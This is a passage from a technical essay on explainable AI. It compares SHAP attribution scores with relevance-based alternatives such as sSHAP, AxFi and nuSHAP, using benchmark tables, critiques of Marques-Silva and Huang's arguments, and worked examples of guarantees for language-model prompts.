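Létoffé and colleagues tested the third value function in their list, the share of inputs with the same prediction, on six small decision trees. Across 112 inputs, the SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, while the modified version, sSHAP, never did. This result is encouraging for classifiers with several classes, although the function has no general guarantee.

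Huang and colleagues compared AxFi's running time with those of SHAP and WFFA. WFFA is an earlier method that scores features by how often they occur in abductive explanations. The average times are presumably in seconds.

| Model and dataset | WFFA | AxFi | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | 0.020 | 0.006 | 26.251 |
| Boosted trees, Wine | 0.457 | 0.473 | 0.001 |
| Boosted trees, Vehicle | 432.669 | 492.592 | 0.001 |
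| Logistic regression, Qt | 0.053 | 0.324 | 0.022 |

AxFi has an advantage on decision trees partly because SHAP's fast algorithm for trees didn't support the library used to train these models, so the experimenters used the slower KernelSHAP. On boosted trees, the number of explanations can become very large.

Marques-Silva reports results for nuSHAP, a prototype that estimates the guarantee-based scores. An exact check is unrealistic for highly complex models, so nuSHAP searches for counterexamples only in a sample, such as the training data. He compared its rankings with SHAP's using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and gives more weight to the top features. The times below are again presumably in seconds.

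| Dataset | Model | Mean overlap | nuSHAP time | SHAP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Decision tree | 0.84 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.37 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Spambase | Nearest neighbours | 0.41 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Coil2000 | Boosted trees | 0.05 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MNIST digits | Neural network | 0.00 | 48.9 | 281.3 |

Marques-Silva concludes that SHAP's results are of "very poor quality". The comparison shows only that the two methods disagree, which is unsurprising because they estimate scores for different value functions. Showing which is more useful would require an independent test, such as measuring how well each ranking predicts the effect of changing features.

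The sample also weakens the guarantee. One of Marques-Silva's examples has seven rows and an input of four 1s. Within those rows, the abductive explanations are {1} and {2, 4}, so feature 3 scores 0. If an eighth row differed from the input only in feature 3 and had a different class, feature 3 would belong to every abductive explanation and its score would rise to 7/12.

### Do relevance and attribution answer the same question?

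In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) anticipate the reply from defenders of SHAP that relevance and SHAP scores were never meant to agree. Relevance concerns which features can settle the prediction, while a SHAP score averages how much each feature moves the expected output. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that irrelevant features should have no importance, and support this with a theorem about adversarial examples, here meaning inputs with a different prediction. Every feature in a minimal set of changes that alters the prediction is relevant, and every relevant feature belongs to some such set.

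The theorem gives relevance a practical meaning, but it isn't independent evidence that relevance is the right standard for importance, because minimal changes are contrastive explanations and relevant features are defined as those in the matching abductive explanations.

In the four-feature classifier, the dispute is about what counts as influence. Learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, which is evidence against the actual output of 0, and the SHAP score reflects that evidence. Relevance depends only on the fact that feature 1 makes no difference once features 2, 3 and 4 are known. Marques-Silva and Huang are right that the SHAP ranking would mislead someone looking for the features that guarantee the prediction, but their examples don't show that the ranking misdescribes each feature's average effect.

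The Upstart sentence shows that an irrelevant word can still have a large effect on the scores. Suppose we want to explain why technology scores higher than finance, and each word is either shown or removed. Technology is ahead whenever "AI" is present, but finance is ahead with "lending" alone. So {AI} is the only abductive explanation, and "lending" is irrelevant. Yet adding "lending" to "AI" cuts technology's lead from 0.79 to 0.23, and the Shapley value of "lending" for that lead is −0.705. An analyst who wants to know how close the model came to choosing finance would need that number.

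### Guarantees for a language model

The first difficulty with a language model is deciding which replacements the guarantee must cover. If any word can replace any other, a prompt with just two words left free has 2.5 billion versions with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The guarantee has to cover all of them, including the many that would be nonsense.

Even if someone could check them all, the scores might be uninformative. Replacing a single unfixed word with "not", for example, could reverse the meaning. If every word in a twenty-word prompt has at least one replacement that changes the prediction, only the full prompt is sufficient, and each word scores 0.05 regardless of the prompt's content.

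Using one neutral replacement per word makes the problem manageable, because the only versions to check are the 2ⁿ coalitions that exact Shapley values already require. An analyst can therefore compute both sets of scores from the same model calls. The guarantee covers only those replacements, but that may be enough for someone who wants to know which words they can delete.

For a numerical output, the analyst must also choose how large a change counts as a different prediction. Upstart's technology score is 0.56 for the full sentence and 0.82 without "lending". With a tolerance of 0.30, "AI" is sufficient on its own, so "AI" scores 1 and "lending" scores 0. With a tolerance of 0.25, only the full sentence is sufficient, and each word scores ½.

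The same difficulty affects a published example. Létoffé and colleagues describe a model whose outputs for the four rows of the first table are −0.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, and set the tolerance at 0.5. They call feature 2 irrelevant, but fixing it leaves only the outputs 1.5 and 1, both within 0.5 of the actual output, so feature 2 is relevant by their own definition. The example works only with a slightly smaller tolerance.

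Randomness in the model's answers is a further problem, because a single changed answer breaks a guarantee. Suppose a prompt has ten words and each version has a 1% chance of giving a different answer at random. Checking a set of five words involves 32 versions, which all give the same answer about 72% of the time. Checking a single word involves 512 versions, which all give the same answer less than 1% of the time, so the check would almost always miss short sufficient sets. Requiring the same answer in, say, 95% of versions would help, but v might no longer be monotone.

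An abductive explanation is more useful for choosing which words to keep than the scores built from it, because it is a set of words that guarantees the prediction. Suppose a prompt has four words and its abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Every word scores ¼, so the scores don't distinguish between the six possible pairs, even though only {1, 2} and {3, 4} guarantee the prediction.
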